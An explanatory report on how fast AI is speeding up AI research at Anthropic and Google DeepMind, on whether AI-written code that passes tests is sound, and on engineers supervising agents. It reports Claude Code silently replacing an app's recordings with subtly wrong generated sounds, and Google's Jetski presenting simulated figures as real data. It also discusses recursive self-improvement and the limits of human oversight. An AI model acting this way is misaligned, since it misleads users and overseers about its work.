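METR conducted its study at Anthropic between August 12 and October 29, 2026, and published its conclusions on November 5. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that the work took the equivalent of two and a half full-time people and included about 15 interviews with staff. METR took no payment, but Anthropic gave it free use of its models, mostly for analyzing the data.

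METR's staff saw benchmark scores for unreleased models, the amounts of computing power used in different kinds of training, the company's own analyses of how much AI was speeding it up, and forecasts for a future model. METR called this access unprecedented, according to *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026). RSI stands for recursive self-improvement, in which AI helps build better AI, which then helps build the next version. However, *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) notes that METR could not freely use Anthropic's internal systems or unreleased models.

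METR concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. These are tasks with a clear right answer or measure of success. METR said it wouldn't be surprised if the true factor was nearer 1.3 or 3. AP (2026) reported the broader claim that Anthropic was developing its AI systems around twice as quickly as a year before. A model can improve quickly on well-specified tasks and more slowly on vague ones, such as deciding which product a company should build.

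The main public evidence was Anthropic's own version of the Epoch Capabilities Index. METR estimated that scores on it rose 1.9 times as fast after October 2025 as before, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. Other reasonable ways of analyzing the scores gave estimates from 1.1 to 2.9.

One difficulty is that a single jump can look like a faster pace at first. Suppose a lab's index used to rise by one point a month. If one unusually good model adds six points at once and the old pace continues, the index will have gained 12 points after six months. It will also have gained 12 if the pace doubles to two points a month. The difference becomes clear only in the next six months, when the index gains six points at the old pace or 12 at the doubled pace.

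Mowshowitz thinks the public models alone could fit the first case, a jump at Claude Mythos with no other change of pace, but that the unreleased models METR included rule it out. Including them raised the estimate from about 1.7, which Anthropic had published with an earlier model, to about 1.9. This is a good reason to give METR's analysis more weight than one based on public releases, but outsiders can't repeat tests on models that only Anthropic has.

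The estimate falls to 1.4 when models from every developer are included. One explanation METR offered is that Anthropic's earlier figures may have been too low, which would exaggerate the later rise and considerably weaken the case for a doubling. The other is that other companies may tune their models to benchmarks more than Anthropic does, in which case Anthropic's own scores would be the better guide to its progress.

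### What Anthropic removed from the assessment

Readers can't check most of the evidence that convinced METR. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) reports that Anthropic, which had the right to remove non-public information, removed a majority of the evidence METR had found most informative. Anthropic's reason was that the information could help competitors speed up. METR could still publish its highest-level conclusions about risk and list the kinds of evidence it had to leave out.

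Mowshowitz infers from this that a stronger case exists in private. He may be right, but METR also wrote that much of the hidden evidence had several plausible interpretations, and that its researchers and Anthropic's were very uncertain how to combine it, so that evidence is unlikely to settle the question on its own.

According to Mowshowitz, METR's staff had not predicted a substantial acceleration, and the researcher Ryan Greenblatt had expected a speedup of only 1.15 to 1.3 times this year. METR's conclusion deserves more trust because it went against its staff's expectations.

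The factor of two also mattered to Anthropic because its Responsible Scaling Policy, the company's own rules on dangerous AI, has a threshold for "dramatically accelerated progress due to AI". *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (Cotra, 2026) explains that the company meets this threshold when capabilities advance twice as fast as the fastest sustained rate before AI contributed much to AI research, and automation is a plausible cause.

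In its public risk report of August, Anthropic wrote that AI had significantly sped up its research, "but not yet by a factor of 2". *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) compares this with the private version, in which Anthropic's central estimate was just below two. Anthropic thought this estimate was more likely too high than too low, but also wrote that the overall factor could plausibly exceed two. METR calculated from figures in the private version that one leading indicator implied a factor of 1.97. The public wording was defensible, but "about two" would have been more informative.

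In early November, Anthropic stated in a filing to sell shares to the public that it "may imminently meet" its early warning threshold. Ajeya Cotra, who works at METR but did not take part in its assessment or see the redacted material, judged that the company had already crossed it. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) found it plausible that Anthropic's models had crossed the threshold by July 15. METR agreed with Anthropic that the risk of a catastrophe from those models was low.

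### How much of the acceleration AI caused

A lab can improve its models faster without AI by hiring more researchers, buying more chips or finding a better way to train them. METR guessed that AI was responsible for about 80% of the current acceleration, but called this judgment substantially uncertain.

If Anthropic's pace has doubled, it is making one extra year of progress per year. On the simplest reading of the 80% figure, AI accounts for 0.8 of that extra year. AI's contribution would be about 0.24 of a year if the pace has risen only 1.3 times, and 1.6 years if it has tripled. A small error in either the pace or the 80% figure therefore makes a large difference to the calculated contribution.

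METR was confident that faster growth in the computing power used for training, the most obvious alternative explanation, did not explain the acceleration. But it thought that other causes besides AI had probably influenced the acceleration of late 2025.

AI progress also accelerated sharply in 2024, apparently for a different reason. According to Epoch AI's *AI capabilities progress has sped up*, the best scores on Epoch's index began rising 90% faster in April 2024. That was before coding agents were in wide use, and it roughly coincided with the rise of reasoning models, which work through a problem in many steps before answering. METR's comparison period began in March 2024, so nearly all of it came after this acceleration. Anthropic was therefore moving about twice as fast as an already unusually high pace, and the rise of reasoning models in 2024 can't by itself explain the difference.

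METR saw no bottleneck that would clearly prevent further acceleration over the next year. Outsiders can't easily assess this judgment because Anthropic redacted the analysis of possible bottlenecks. One obvious candidate is a shortage of chips for experiments, which faster coding agents would not relieve.

### Koray Kavukcuoglu on self-improvement at Google DeepMind

At the end of November, Koray Kavukcuoglu, who took charge of Google DeepMind in August, told the Financial Times that recursive self-improvement had contributed to Gemini's recent gains and faster releases. His description of the lab's progress was much closer to METR's. The News International's *Google DeepMind chief credits AI betterment for faster Gemini releases* (2026) reports that he considered recursive self-improvement a major factor.

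Kavukcuoglu's account covers much more than writing code. According to Faisal (2026), in *DeepMind Says Its AI Is Helping Build Itself*, AI systems help researchers design models, tune their settings, generate training data and find faults in their successors. Kavukcuoglu did not claim that this process runs by itself. According to 羅 (2026), in *DeepMind主管 AI已助自身改良*, he added that Google would never remove human supervision entirely, because systems more capable than people could get out of control.

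He gave no percentage and no comparison with what Google would have achieved otherwise. The release schedule is also limited evidence. Google released four Gemini 4 models between October 13 and November 18, but they belong to one family and make different trade-offs, so they don't represent four successive rounds of improvement. Carbon is for difficult problems that need long reasoning, Hydrogen is for quick everyday tasks, and Neon is in between. Gemini 3.5 Pro was also delayed in July, so some of the autumn releases may have bunched together.

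Kavukcuoglu is better placed than almost anyone to know what his researchers do with AI, but he was speaking for a company with new models to sell. The safety report is the better source for what Google had measured by October, though the interview is a reason to expect the company's next report to differ.

### How the findings can differ

DeepMind's finding and METR's could both be right, because they concern different companies. Boris Cherny estimated that AI was writing nearly all of Anthropic's code in January, three months before Google put its own share at 75%. In July, Pichai also named coding as an area where Google needed to improve. If Anthropic had better coding agents and used them earlier, its research would have sped up first.

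METR and Google also used different periods. METR compared the year from October 2025 with the 19 months before it. Google judged Argon against a trend that began in late 2024, so it included much of the period in which METR found a faster pace. A recent change in pace is harder to detect in a longer trend with only a few models. The disagreement may also be smaller than "no significant acceleration" and "twice as fast" suggest, since METR's lowest alternative estimate, 1.1, would be very difficult to distinguish from a constant rate.

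Even in a single lab, faster coding takes time to produce a better model. An engineer might use an agent in April to build a tool for running experiments. Her colleagues use it through May and June to test ideas, and the best ideas go into a training run over the summer. The company then tests the model and releases it in the autumn. A model released in October may therefore owe more to how the lab worked in spring than to how it works at release. Agents directly generated 7.5% of DeepMind's changes in April and 11.9% in September. On the schedule above, that increase would mainly affect models released in 2027.

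This lag could partly reconcile Kavukcuoglu's statement with the report. Neon came out just over a month after Argon, too soon for a large change in coding habits to affect a new cycle of research. More likely, his statement and the report concern different things. AI can be a major factor in a lab's work by designing experiments and producing training data, while the whole process still moves at roughly its old speed because people or chips limit the remaining steps. His remark about faster releases is harder to reconcile with the October finding, unless the change came very recently.

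Measures of AI's role in research would help to separate these possibilities. In *Measuring AI R&D Automation*, Chan, Padarath and colleagues (2026) warn that capability benchmarks may not reflect how much of the work companies have really automated. One measure they propose is the capital share of spending on AI research. If AI is replacing researchers' labor, a lab should spend a growing part of its budget on computing and less on salaries. But the share also rises when chips become more expensive or a lab decides to train a larger model. Google and Anthropic could correct for this by separating the computing power that agents use for research from that used to train and serve models.

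## Whether code that passes its tests is good software

Writing code faster helps a company only if the code is worth keeping. After reporting Brockman's 80%, The Next Web raised an objection, which it attributed to Gary Marcus, that a model can write code that compiles (so a machine can run it) and passes its tests without producing correct, secure, maintainable and well-designed software. The outlet gave no quotation or source. Marcus later used the opening words of the passage as the title of a newsletter post, so he presumably accepts the summary. His own writing on coding is more specific, however, and has changed since 2025.

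### Marcus's argument

Tests check only the cases somebody chose. Good software also has to handle other cases, resist attackers and stay easy to change. Code can therefore pass its tests and still be bad, so merging a huge amount of test-passing AI code doesn't show that a company has automated software engineering.

Kevin Roose, a New York Times columnist, had built small apps with AI, including one that suggested lunches from a photograph of a fridge. Marcus (March 2025) objected in *Decoding (and debunking) Hard Fork’s Kevin Roose* that debugging code is a different job from writing it, and that maintaining it years later is harder still. He found a program on GitHub that already did nearly what Roose's app did, and argued that the real test was whether AI could build something new. He also thought the last 20% of a solution is often extremely difficult, and expected errors in AI-written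 code to persist for decades.

In August 2025, Marcus and Hamiel's *LLMs + Coding Agents = Security Nightmare* addressed security. That autumn, Marcus's *Is vibe coding dying?* repeated his prediction that "vibe coding" would never be remotely reliable for complex products. He used the term to mean amateurs using AI to build what used to take a team of engineers, so this criticism applies less to Google and OpenAI, whose engineers can read what the AI writes.

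Marcus conceded more in February 2026. In *About that Matt Shumer post that has nearly 50 million views*, he agreed that something had changed recently, but wrote that "it’s not clear that the code they are creating is secure or trustworthy". He quoted a programmer friend who thought AI becomes more dangerous as it comes closer to appearing right, because people stop checking. He also retold a story from the writer Kelsey Piper, whose app used recordings of English sounds. Claude Code deleted the recordings and replaced them with AI-generated sounds that were all subtly wrong. The app would still have passed a test that only checked whether each sound file existed.

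In April, Marcus used the title of *The biggest advance in AI since the LLM* to describe Claude Code, but added that it was nowhere near perfect. In May, in *Misplaced panic over AI progress*, he called Anthropic's Mythos "awfully good at coding relative to its predecessors". His complaint by then was about reliability. He objected that METR's best-known measure of AI progress, how long a task a model can complete half the time, does not address reliability because it requires only 50% success.

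### A function that passes three tests

Suppose an agent at the online shop has to write a function that works out what a customer owes. It produces this:

```python
def amount_due(order, code):
    print("Pricing order:", order)
    discount = {"SPRING10": 10}.get(code.strip(), 0)
    return order["total"] - discount
```

The `print` line records the order in the server's log. The next line trims stray spaces from the discount code and looks it up in a list, which gives $10 for SPRING10 and nothing for any other code. The last line subtracts the discount from the total. The agent also writes three tests:

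| Order total | Code | Expected | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| $50 | SPRING10 | $40 | $40 |
| $50 | SPRING10 and a space | $40 | $40 |
| $50 | WINTER | $50 | $50 |

All three tests pass. But when a customer uses SPRING10 to buy a $6 mug, the function returns −$4. Depending on the payment system, either the checkout fails or the shop pays the customer $4.

The function also exposes the customer's name and address to anyone who can open the log, because the order it logs includes them. It duplicates logic from the shop's shared function for discount codes, so when the offer ends and an engineer removes SPRING10 from that function, this copy will still accept it.

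A fourth test, with a $6 order, would catch the negative price. A test could also check that no address appears in the log, though someone would have to think of it. The duplicate list is harder to catch because it gives the right price until the offer ends, so tests that compare prices will pass until then.

A person in a hurry could have written the same four lines. The example supports the logic of Marcus's argument, but only evidence from real projects can show how often AI code has such faults and whether it has more of them than human code.

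### How maintainers judged AI patches

METR's *Many SWE-bench-Passing PRs Would Not Be Merged into Main* (2026) provides the most direct evidence on whether passing tests is enough. SWE-bench Verified is a benchmark of 500 real problems from open-source Python projects. A model gets the old code and a description of the problem, then writes a patch, a proposed set of edits. As Epoch AI explains, the benchmark then runs tests that failed because of the bug and should now pass, and tests that passed before and should still pass.

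Researchers already had reason to doubt those tests. A 2025 York University analysis of the benchmark's original version, cited in *challenges of AI-based software development* (Jackson and Meng, 2026), found that 31% of the patches counted as correct had passed because the tests were incomplete. People screened the problems in the Verified version, but according to METR they did so to remove tests that reject good patches, which does little about tests that accept bad ones.

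METR asked four active maintainers, the people who decide what goes into a project, to review 296 AI patches, most of which had passed the tests. The maintainers worked on scikit-learn, Sphinx and pytest, three widely used Python projects. They did not know whether a person or an AI had written each patch. The AI patches came from five models released between mid-2024 and September 2025.

The maintainers also reviewed 47 human patches that the same projects had merged years before, and accepted 68% of them. METR therefore divided each model's acceptance rate by 68%, so a rate of 34% counted as 50%. Even after this adjustment, maintainers would have turned down roughly half of the AI patches that passed the tests.

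Reviewers rejected patches for three main reasons. Some patches did not fix the reported problem, some broke other code, and some worked but were verbose or ignored the project's conventions. The mix changed as models improved. Claude Opus 4 passed about as many reviews as Claude 3.7 Sonnet, but many more of its failures were due only to code quality. Claude Sonnet 4.5 improved mostly on code quality. GPT-5 was noticeably weaker on code quality than Anthropic's models.

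METR also estimated the longest tasks each model could complete with a 50% success rate, measured by how long a person would need to do them. For Claude Sonnet 4.5, the estimate was about 50 minutes when success meant passing the tests and about eight minutes when it meant satisfying the maintainers. METR considers the large gap between such estimates reliable, but not its finding that the models improved more slowly by the maintainers' standard. That finding disappeared when METR included only models that were the best available when released.

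The study supports Marcus on the limits of tests, but it is weaker evidence about what AI can do. Each model had a single attempt, whereas a human contributor can revise a patch after a reviewer's comments, so METR doesn't claim that the models were incapable of writing acceptable patches. The human patches had another advantage, because a reviewer might recognize code already in the project. But METR also told the maintainers to ignore missing tests, which favored the AI.

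The models METR used are also old now. The newest came out two months before Claude Opus 4.5, which *November Inflection* (Fowler, 2026) treats as a turning point in AI programming. METR's result therefore doesn't establish that maintainers would still reject half of the test-passing patches from models released in late 2026.

### Security tests of generated code

Security results include newer models. Veracode, which sells software that looks for security flaws, gives models programming tasks in which a careless answer would contain a known type of flaw. Its *LLMs Are Getting Smarter, But Not Safer* (July 2026) reports that nearly all the code had valid syntax but only 56% passed the security check. That average, across more than 100 models, has hardly changed in a year.

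New models did not do much better on their own than the average of old and new models, which is bound to move slowly. Veracode's *2026 GenAI Code Security Report* tested 11 new models on 80 tasks. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 came first with 68%, and six of the others scored between 50% and 53%. Earlier in the year, Digitalisation World's *Why LLMs are plateauing* had reported scores of 70% and above for GPT-5's reasoning models, so the top score doesn't seem to have risen. Models that specialized in code did no better than general ones, and large models barely beat small ones.

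The scores varied much more by programming language and type of flaw. Models passed 63% of the tasks in Python but only 30% in Java, though only Java showed a clear upward trend. Veracode's *Is AI-Generated Code Secure?* (2026) gives a pass rate of 15% for cross-site scripting. In this kind of attack, someone enters code where an online shop expects text such as a product review. If the shop displays the text without making it harmless, other customers' browsers run the code, which may let the attacker act in their accounts. Software with this flaw would still pass an ordinary test that posts a harmless review and checks that it appears.

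Veracode tested the models' first drafts, written without instructions about security and without the tools, checks and human review that a company might add. According to Veracode, the tasks covered four languages and four categories of flaw. Security mattered in all of them, so the 44% failure rate can't be the share of all AI-written code that is unsafe. Veracode also sells a product that repairs such flaws. Its leaderboard compares models only with one another, not with people doing the same tasks, so readers can't tell whether the 56% pass rate is worse than an engineer would achieve in a first draft.

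Some coverage ignored these limits. *AI Coding Writes 75% of Google Code but Fails Security* (Blake, 2026) put Google's AI code share next to the 55% average from Veracode's 2025 report. The headline made the 55% sound like a result for Google, but Veracode had not tested Google's codebase.

*Not All Agents Are Equal* (Kraishan, 2026) compared 33,596 pull requests from five coding agents with 4,027 from people, all submitted to public GitHub projects between December 2024 and July 2025. A program searched the added code for patterns that often indicate a security problem, such as a password written directly into the code. It found at least one such pattern in 2.9% of the agents' pull requests and 4.6% of the human ones.

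Rates varied widely among the agents. Claude Code's was 9.5%, twice the human rate, but its typical pull request was also more than nine times as long as a human one, so there was more code in which to make a mistake. A search for patterns can find a password but would probably miss the leak in the shop's log, because printing a variable looks harmless unless you know what it contains. People also choose which jobs to give an agent, and may keep the sensitive ones for themselves. Kraishan's result is therefore good evidence that agents weren't filling projects with obvious security mistakes, but it doesn't show whether they were making subtler ones.

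### Faults and rework after merging

*Debt Behind the AI Boom* (Liu, Widyasari and colleagues, 2026) followed AI-written code after it entered projects. The study examined about 302,600 commits from 6,299 GitHub codebases. A commit is a saved set of edits, usually smaller than a pull request. The researchers ran the same checking programs on the code before and after each commit to count only the problems the commit introduced.

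The study found 484,366 problems in code committed with AI tools. About 89% were code smells, signs of poor design that don't necessarily stop a program from working. Depending on the tool, between 7.5% and 14.8% of commits introduced at least one problem. Those shares imply an average of roughly 11 to 21 problems per faulty commit, so the problems were concentrated in a minority of commits.

One of these commits went into librealsense, Intel's software for depth-sensing cameras. GitHub Copilot had replaced a number with a name, `DEVICE_INIT_SLEEP_SEC`, but never defined the name. The program failed when it reached that line, so running it once would have exposed the fault. A maintainer added the missing one-line definition three weeks later.

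Liu and colleagues found that 22.7% of the problems they tracked were still in the latest versions of the codebases. Engineers may not have fixed all of the other 77.3%, because a problem also disappears when someone deletes or rewrites the code around it. The study covered only AI-written commits, so it doesn't show whether AI introduces more problems than people do.

Studies with a human comparison disagree about later work on the code. Kraishan looked for reverts, another word for rollbacks, in the 90 days after each merge:

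| Author | Reverted within 90 days |
|---|---|
| OpenAI Codex | 6.1% |
| Claude Code | 10.5% |
| Cursor | 11.4% |
| People | 11.5% |
| GitHub Copilot | 12.5% |
| Devin | 14.5% |

Only Codex and Devin differed from the human rate by more than chance could easily explain. Kraishan concluded that the feared technical debt, meaning shortcuts that make later work harder, had not appeared in these projects within 90 days. The search for reverts relied on the messages engineers attach to their edits, so it missed bad code that someone rewrote without saying so.

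Kraishan also divided the number of later commits by the size of the original change. By this measure, Claude Code's changes needed far less rework than people's, with a median of 0.5 later commits per 100 changed lines against 5.3. But most of that gap may come from dividing by size, because a typical Claude Code pull request had 495 changed lines and a typical human one had 52. At those sizes, the two rates work out to nearly the same number of later commits, about 2.5 for Claude Code and 2.8 for people.

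Other choices of method can even reverse the answer. *Revisiting the Survival of Agent-Attributed Code* (2026) found that the same code from Devin could appear to last longer than human code or to need changes sooner, depending on how researchers measured it. Results also reversed between individual projects. In one, people later modified 17% of the lines that agents had written under supervision and 93% of the human lines. In another, the figures were 73% and 1%, though the 73% came from only 30 lines. *Will It Survive?* (2026) agrees with Kraishan that agents' code does not need more rework than human code, but lists other studies that found more repairs. It also found that a file's size and recent history are better predictors of future edits than who wrote the code.

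*More Code, Less Reuse* (2026) found that AI agents write more redundant code than people do, specifically code that does the same job as existing code but is written differently. *To What Extent Does Agent-generated Code Require Maintenance?* (2026) cites earlier research which found that when agents tidied up existing code, they mostly made superficial changes, such as adding annotations, while people made a wider range of structural improvements.

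Claude Code may be an example of AI-written software that works but is poorly structured. After its source code leaked, Marcus called a central section a mess, with 3,167 lines and 486 branching points, nested up to 12 levels deep. It isn't clear how much of that section AI wrote. Marcus still considered Claude Code the biggest advance in AI since the language model. Customers pay for software that works, and they notice poor structure only later, if repairs become slow or break other features.

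*Revisiting the Survival of Agent-Attributed Code* found that people made almost nine in ten of the later commits that modified agents' code. This is relevant to Marcus's conclusion because a project where agents write the code and people still maintain it has automated only part of the work of developing software.

### Whether reviewers catch what tests miss

Human-written code can also pass its tests and fail later. Maintainers in METR's study rejected nearly a third of the human patches, and engineers in Kraishan's sample reverted more than a tenth of the human changes. This is why companies review code as well as test it. OpenAI requires a human to be accountable for all merged code, including code written by AI.

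Review can catch some of what tests miss. METR's maintainers noticed patches that passed the tests but broke other code. But *More Code, Less Reuse* found that reviewers reacted less negatively to AI pull requests than to human ones, even though the AI pull requests contained more duplication. Reviewers may be less suspicious of code that looks tidy, which is close to what Marcus's friend feared.

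The amount of code is another obstacle. Liu and colleagues mention a compiler project at Anthropic in which Claude added nearly 500,000 lines within a few weeks. At 500 lines an hour, a reviewer would need nearly 1,000 hours, or about 25 working weeks, to read it all, so no single reviewer could have read it closely in the time it took to write.

It is also hard to tell afterward whether AI-written code caused a failure. Amazon's retail site had several serious outages in one week in March 2026, including one that lasted six hours and stopped customers from checking out. Wharton's *Governing AI Agents* reports that internal documents mentioned a "trend of incidents" linked to "Gen-AI assisted changes". Amazon said only one incident directly involved AI tools and that faulty AI-generated code was not the root cause. Because the cause is disputed, the outages are weak evidence either way.

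### AI that checks AI's code

Companies can also use AI to do more checking than people would have time for. Willison (2026) quotes Anthropic's Boris Cherny as saying in September that production code from Claude should meet a higher standard than human code. Anthropic has Claude test whole features from start to finish, review changes for ordinary bugs and security problems, and reorganize old code. Every day it also runs fuzzers, which are programs that try huge numbers of unusual inputs to find failures. Cherny said that without such measures, a company could end up with "a mess that is hard to maintain".

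A fuzzer would soon try a $6 order, but the function doesn't crash on that order, so the fuzzer would detect the fault only if someone had specified that a price must never be negative. An AI reviewer might infer that rule by itself and could also ask why the code logs an address, which gives it an advantage here over a test that only compares prices.

How much checking helps depends on how much it catches. In 2025 Marcus quoted Demis Hassabis, who then led Google DeepMind, on an agent that makes mistakes in 1% of its steps over a job of 5,000 steps. If each mistake ruins the job and mistakes are independent, the chance of success is

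(1 − e × (1 − c))^n

Here e is the error rate per step, c is the proportion of errors that the agent catches and repairs, and n is the number of steps. If e is 1% and the agent catches no errors, its chance of getting through 100 steps is about 37%, and its chance of getting through 5,000 is practically zero. If it catches 90% of errors, the chance for 5,000 steps is still under 1%, but if it catches 99%, the chance rises to about 61%. A small change in the proportion of errors caught can therefore determine whether a long job is likely to succeed, which may be part of the reason agents seemed to improve so suddenly in late 2025.

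AI reviewers miss errors. Salesforce's *VIBEPASS*, a 2026 benchmark, found that leading models, including GPT-5, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.6, had near-perfect scores for writing code but did much worse at finding and repairing subtle bugs. Those three models are older than the best models of late 2026. A model may also misunderstand a request in the same way when it writes the code and when it writes the tests. If the shop's agent wrongly thinks SPRING10 means 10% off, it will write a test that expects 10% off, and the test will pass.

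### Proofs in place of tests

For some software, engineers can replace tests with formal verification. They state precisely what a program must do, and a computer checks a mathematical proof that the program always does it. Marcus is enthusiastic about this method and wrote in May that it applies straightforwardly to coding and mathematics.

The shop could repair its function by changing the last line to return the larger of zero and the discounted total. If t is the order total and d is the discount, and neither is negative, the shop wants to know that

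0 ≤ max(0, t − d) ≤ t

If d is no greater than t, the result is t − d, and otherwise it is 0. Either way, the result lies between 0 and t. The proof covers every possible order, not only the three that were tested.

Proofs used to be too laborious for most business software, and agents that can write them may change that. OpenAI's chip designers already relied on verification when they put off reading a model's optimization until after their deadline. But a proof only shows that a program does what the statement requires. The statement above doesn't mention the log or the second list of codes, so a function with both faults would satisfy it. It also doesn't specify whether the customer with the $6 mug should keep her unused $4 as credit, which the marketing department has to decide.

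### How the argument stands in late 2026

Tests cover only the cases chosen for them, however new the model that wrote the code. This limit is becoming less important in practice, because agents can write and run far more tests than an engineer would have had time for, and proofs can sometimes cover every case. Good software still needs more than passing tests. The strongest recent evidence for this concerns security, where Veracode's low scores include models from 2026.

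It is much less certain that AI code is worse than human code. Most comparisons of the two use models from 2025 or earlier, and even those gave mixed results for security and rework. The programmer George Hotz still thinks agents do more harm than good. According to The Decoder, he tried them for six months and found that they produce prototypes quickly but fail on the details. By contrast, Pichai reported in October that Google's rollback rate had fallen by about a third, though only over four weeks.

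Marcus's conclusion about volume holds even if the newest models write better code than most people. The share of code written by AI doesn't include the decisions about what to build or the work of keeping it running, and even at Google DeepMind, agents working alone produced only a small part of the changes in September. But the conclusion is modest, because it leaves open how much of the remaining work AI could do. His prediction that errors would persist for decades goes well beyond the evidence. So far, researchers have mostly followed agents' code for months, while Marcus was also talking about maintaining it a decade later.

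## What engineers and companies report about the work

Engineers and managers can describe things that benchmarks and the share of code written by AI don't measure, such as how they spend the day. Most say they type less code and spend more time supervising AI. They disagree about whether this has made the work faster or better.

### From typing code to supervising agents

Two years ago, the online shop's engineer might have spent a whole morning on one repair. Now she makes a dozen decisions by noon without typing any code. She starts the day by asking one agent to look into a slow search page, another to add gift cards to the phone app, and a third to update an old library. While they run, she reads a colleague's change. The second agent stops with a question about whether gift cards expire, and she has to find out from marketing. The first agent produces a fix that turns out to hide half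 the products.

Prashanth Chandrasekar, who runs Stack Overflow, a question-and-answer site for programmers, said in the results of its annual survey that "every individual becomes almost a manager of agents" (Stack Overflow, 2026). This resembles Brockman's description of OpenAI's engineers as managers.

Tyson Singer, who heads technology at Spotify, writes in *AI Changed How Spotify Builds* that the company makes large-scale automated changes every day and merges most of them as soon as they pass safety checks, without waiting for a reviewer. Agents now handle some of the more complex changes, and a recent Java migration across the company's backend services took three days. Engineers design the checks and need to be available when the checks miss something. This year an automated upgrade passed every check, then failed in production and affected users. Spotify now schedules automated changes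 for hours when the team that owns the code is at work.

Most developers give agents less freedom. Stack Overflow's *Agents on a leash* (2026) reports on a late-April survey of 1,100 developers and other professionals. The share using agents at work had risen from 31% in 2025 to 59%, and daily use from 14% to 37%. But 63% rarely or never let agents run entirely by themselves. Among those describing their agent workflows, 69% used a single agent and 16% used several that overlapped or worked together. If the "task forces" in Pichai's post of that month were typical of Google, its engineers worked very differently from most of these respondents.

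Developers also use AI less for running live systems than for writing or debugging code. In Stack Overflow's *The results of the 2026 Developer Survey are here!* (2026), 67% of those developing with AI used it to generate code in areas they knew and 61% used it for debugging. Only 20% used it to deploy, operate or troubleshoot production systems.

### The Jetski memes at Google

In June 2026, the technology news site 404 Media reported that Google employees were mocking the company's AI tools on Memegen, an internal message board for jokes. In the most popular example, which got more than 400 upvotes, an employee had asked Jetski, one of the tools, where the numbers in a report came from. Jetski answered that a "secondary sub-agent" had simulated them instead of taking them from live systems. Another meme showed the author of a huge AI-written code change as a dancing Barbie and the reviewers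 as a haunted-looking Robert Oppenheimer.

One engineer told 404 Media that AI had relieved the pressure on writing code but that "everything else has become the bottleneck", including testing and build times across Google, delays in human review, and slow infrastructure. He said many of his colleagues were concluding that Google had built its systems and culture to be stable and "intentionally slow", and that this was hindering the push to speed up with AI.

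He also described pressure to "inflate counter factual metrics", meaning estimates of how long a project would have taken without AI. He said he could easily have AI generate 100 tasks, but finishing the job still needed a person and took as long as ever. If the shop's engineer finishes a project in ten days and her manager reports that it would have taken 40 by hand, the shop can claim a fourfold speedup even though nobody can check the 40-day estimate.

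Pressure of this kind could distort a claim like Pichai's that a migration went six times faster, which depends on an estimate of how long engineers would have needed without agents. It would not distort the 75% figure, which comes from counting AI-generated code and requires no such estimate.

A Google spokesperson replied that the company encourages engineers to test and criticize its internal tools, and that it was "critical that we maintain humans in the loop". After the story appeared, Google asked 404 Media to publish a slightly different statement without the remark about humans in the loop, according to a note by the reporter, Emanuel Maiberg, quoted by Willison (2026).

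Google withdrew an assurance about human oversight six weeks after Pichai qualified the 75% figure by saying that engineers approved the code. The withdrawal doesn't show that Google had changed its rules. Google DeepMind's safety report still said in October that people remained involved, and the press office may have been avoiding a promise that could become outdated.

### What anonymous accounts can support

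One employee put the number of anti-AI memes in the "high hundreds / thousands" over a year. Maiberg had seen dozens and could not confirm the total. Google has well over 100,000 employees, so even 400 upvotes come from a tiny fraction of them. People also have little reason to post a joke about a report that Jetski got right. The memes therefore can't show how often Jetski invents numbers or how many engineers dislike it.

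Anonymous accounts are better evidence that a problem exists, and of how it arises, than of how common it is. One genuine screenshot is enough to show that Jetski once made up figures, but readers can't inspect the original because 404 Media published recreations to protect its sources. The engineer's description of the bottlenecks deserves more weight because the Harvard study of 718 companies independently found that code review was absorbing the gains from agents. His claim about inflated estimates has no such support. It is plausible, and METR's trial showed that developers overestimate their time savings even without pressure from a manager, but one person's account can't show how common that pressure is at Google.

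Anonymous engineers can criticize their employer's tools without risking their jobs, but readers can't tell which team they are on or whether another grievance influenced their account. A second Google employee told 404 Media that managers had canceled a testing project and moved the employee to one about agents. The employee felt burnt out and was looking for another job. This account is direct evidence of how the company's priorities affected one engineer, but weak evidence about the quality of the tools.

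### Why review becomes a bottleneck

Suppose the shop's engineers can review 12 changes a day between them. If changes arrive at random and some take longer to read than others, a standard formula for queues gives the average time from submission to approval, in working days:

W = 1 / (r − a)

Here r is the number of changes the reviewers can handle in a day, and a is the number that arrive each day. The formula applies only while a is smaller than r.

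| Changes submitted per day | Average time to approval |
|---|---|
| 10 | half a day |
| 11 | 1 day |
| 11.5 | 2 days |
| 15 | keeps growing, because the backlog grows by 3 changes a day |

The wait quadruples when submissions rise by only 15%, from 10 a day to 11.5, because the reviewers no longer have quiet hours in which to catch up. At 15 a day, submissions exceed the 12 that the reviewers can handle, so the backlog keeps growing. After 20 working days, 60 changes are waiting, and a new one waits five days for review. The shop submits 50% more changes than before but merges only 20% more, 12 a day instead of 10. Some of the waiting changes will also conflict with code merged in the meantime, so engineers will have to update and test them again.

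The shop could clear the queue by spending half as long on each review, which would raise r to 24 but probably let more faults through. It could also have an AI tool do a first review, ask for smaller changes, or limit how many each engineer may have open. If engineers used some of the time they now save on typing to increase their total review time by a third, r would rise to 16, just enough to keep up with 15 submissions a day. Agents create a lasting bottleneck only if the shop expects its engineers to use all the saved time to produce more changes.

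Companies that sell tools for building and testing software report similar queues. *AI-generated changes create review bottlenecks in software delivery* (Pogorelec, 2026) describes a JetBrains survey in which teams using AI said the volume of generated changes slowed reviews and made reliability hard to assess. CircleCI, whose service runs builds and tests, examined 22 million automated runs from August 2026. *Your AI software factory has an inventory problem* (Confident Commit, 2026) reports that activity on feature branches, where engineers prepare changes before merging them, had risen 40% since the first quarter, but most teams were not releasing software any faster.

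The CircleCI data also show that runs were finishing faster and that the success rate on the main codebase had recovered from a five-year low. Automated testing may therefore be adapting to agents sooner than human review is, at least among CircleCI's customers. Google's engineers had complained about both testing and review in the spring.

Honeycomb, a company that makes software for monitoring other software, seems to have avoided the worst of the review queue. QCon AI's *Reflections on the 2x Initiative at Honeycomb* (2026), the announcement of a talk by two Honeycomb engineers, reports that the number of pull requests merged into the company's main codebase on its busiest weekdays rose from about 30 in early 2025 to about 74 in April 2026 and has held steady since. AI was involved in most of the increase, but the speakers acknowledge other causes that they can't separate from it. Honeycomb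 could not have kept merging at this rate if review had stayed as slow as before, so it either found more review capacity or accepted lighter review.

### What developers estimate about their code and time

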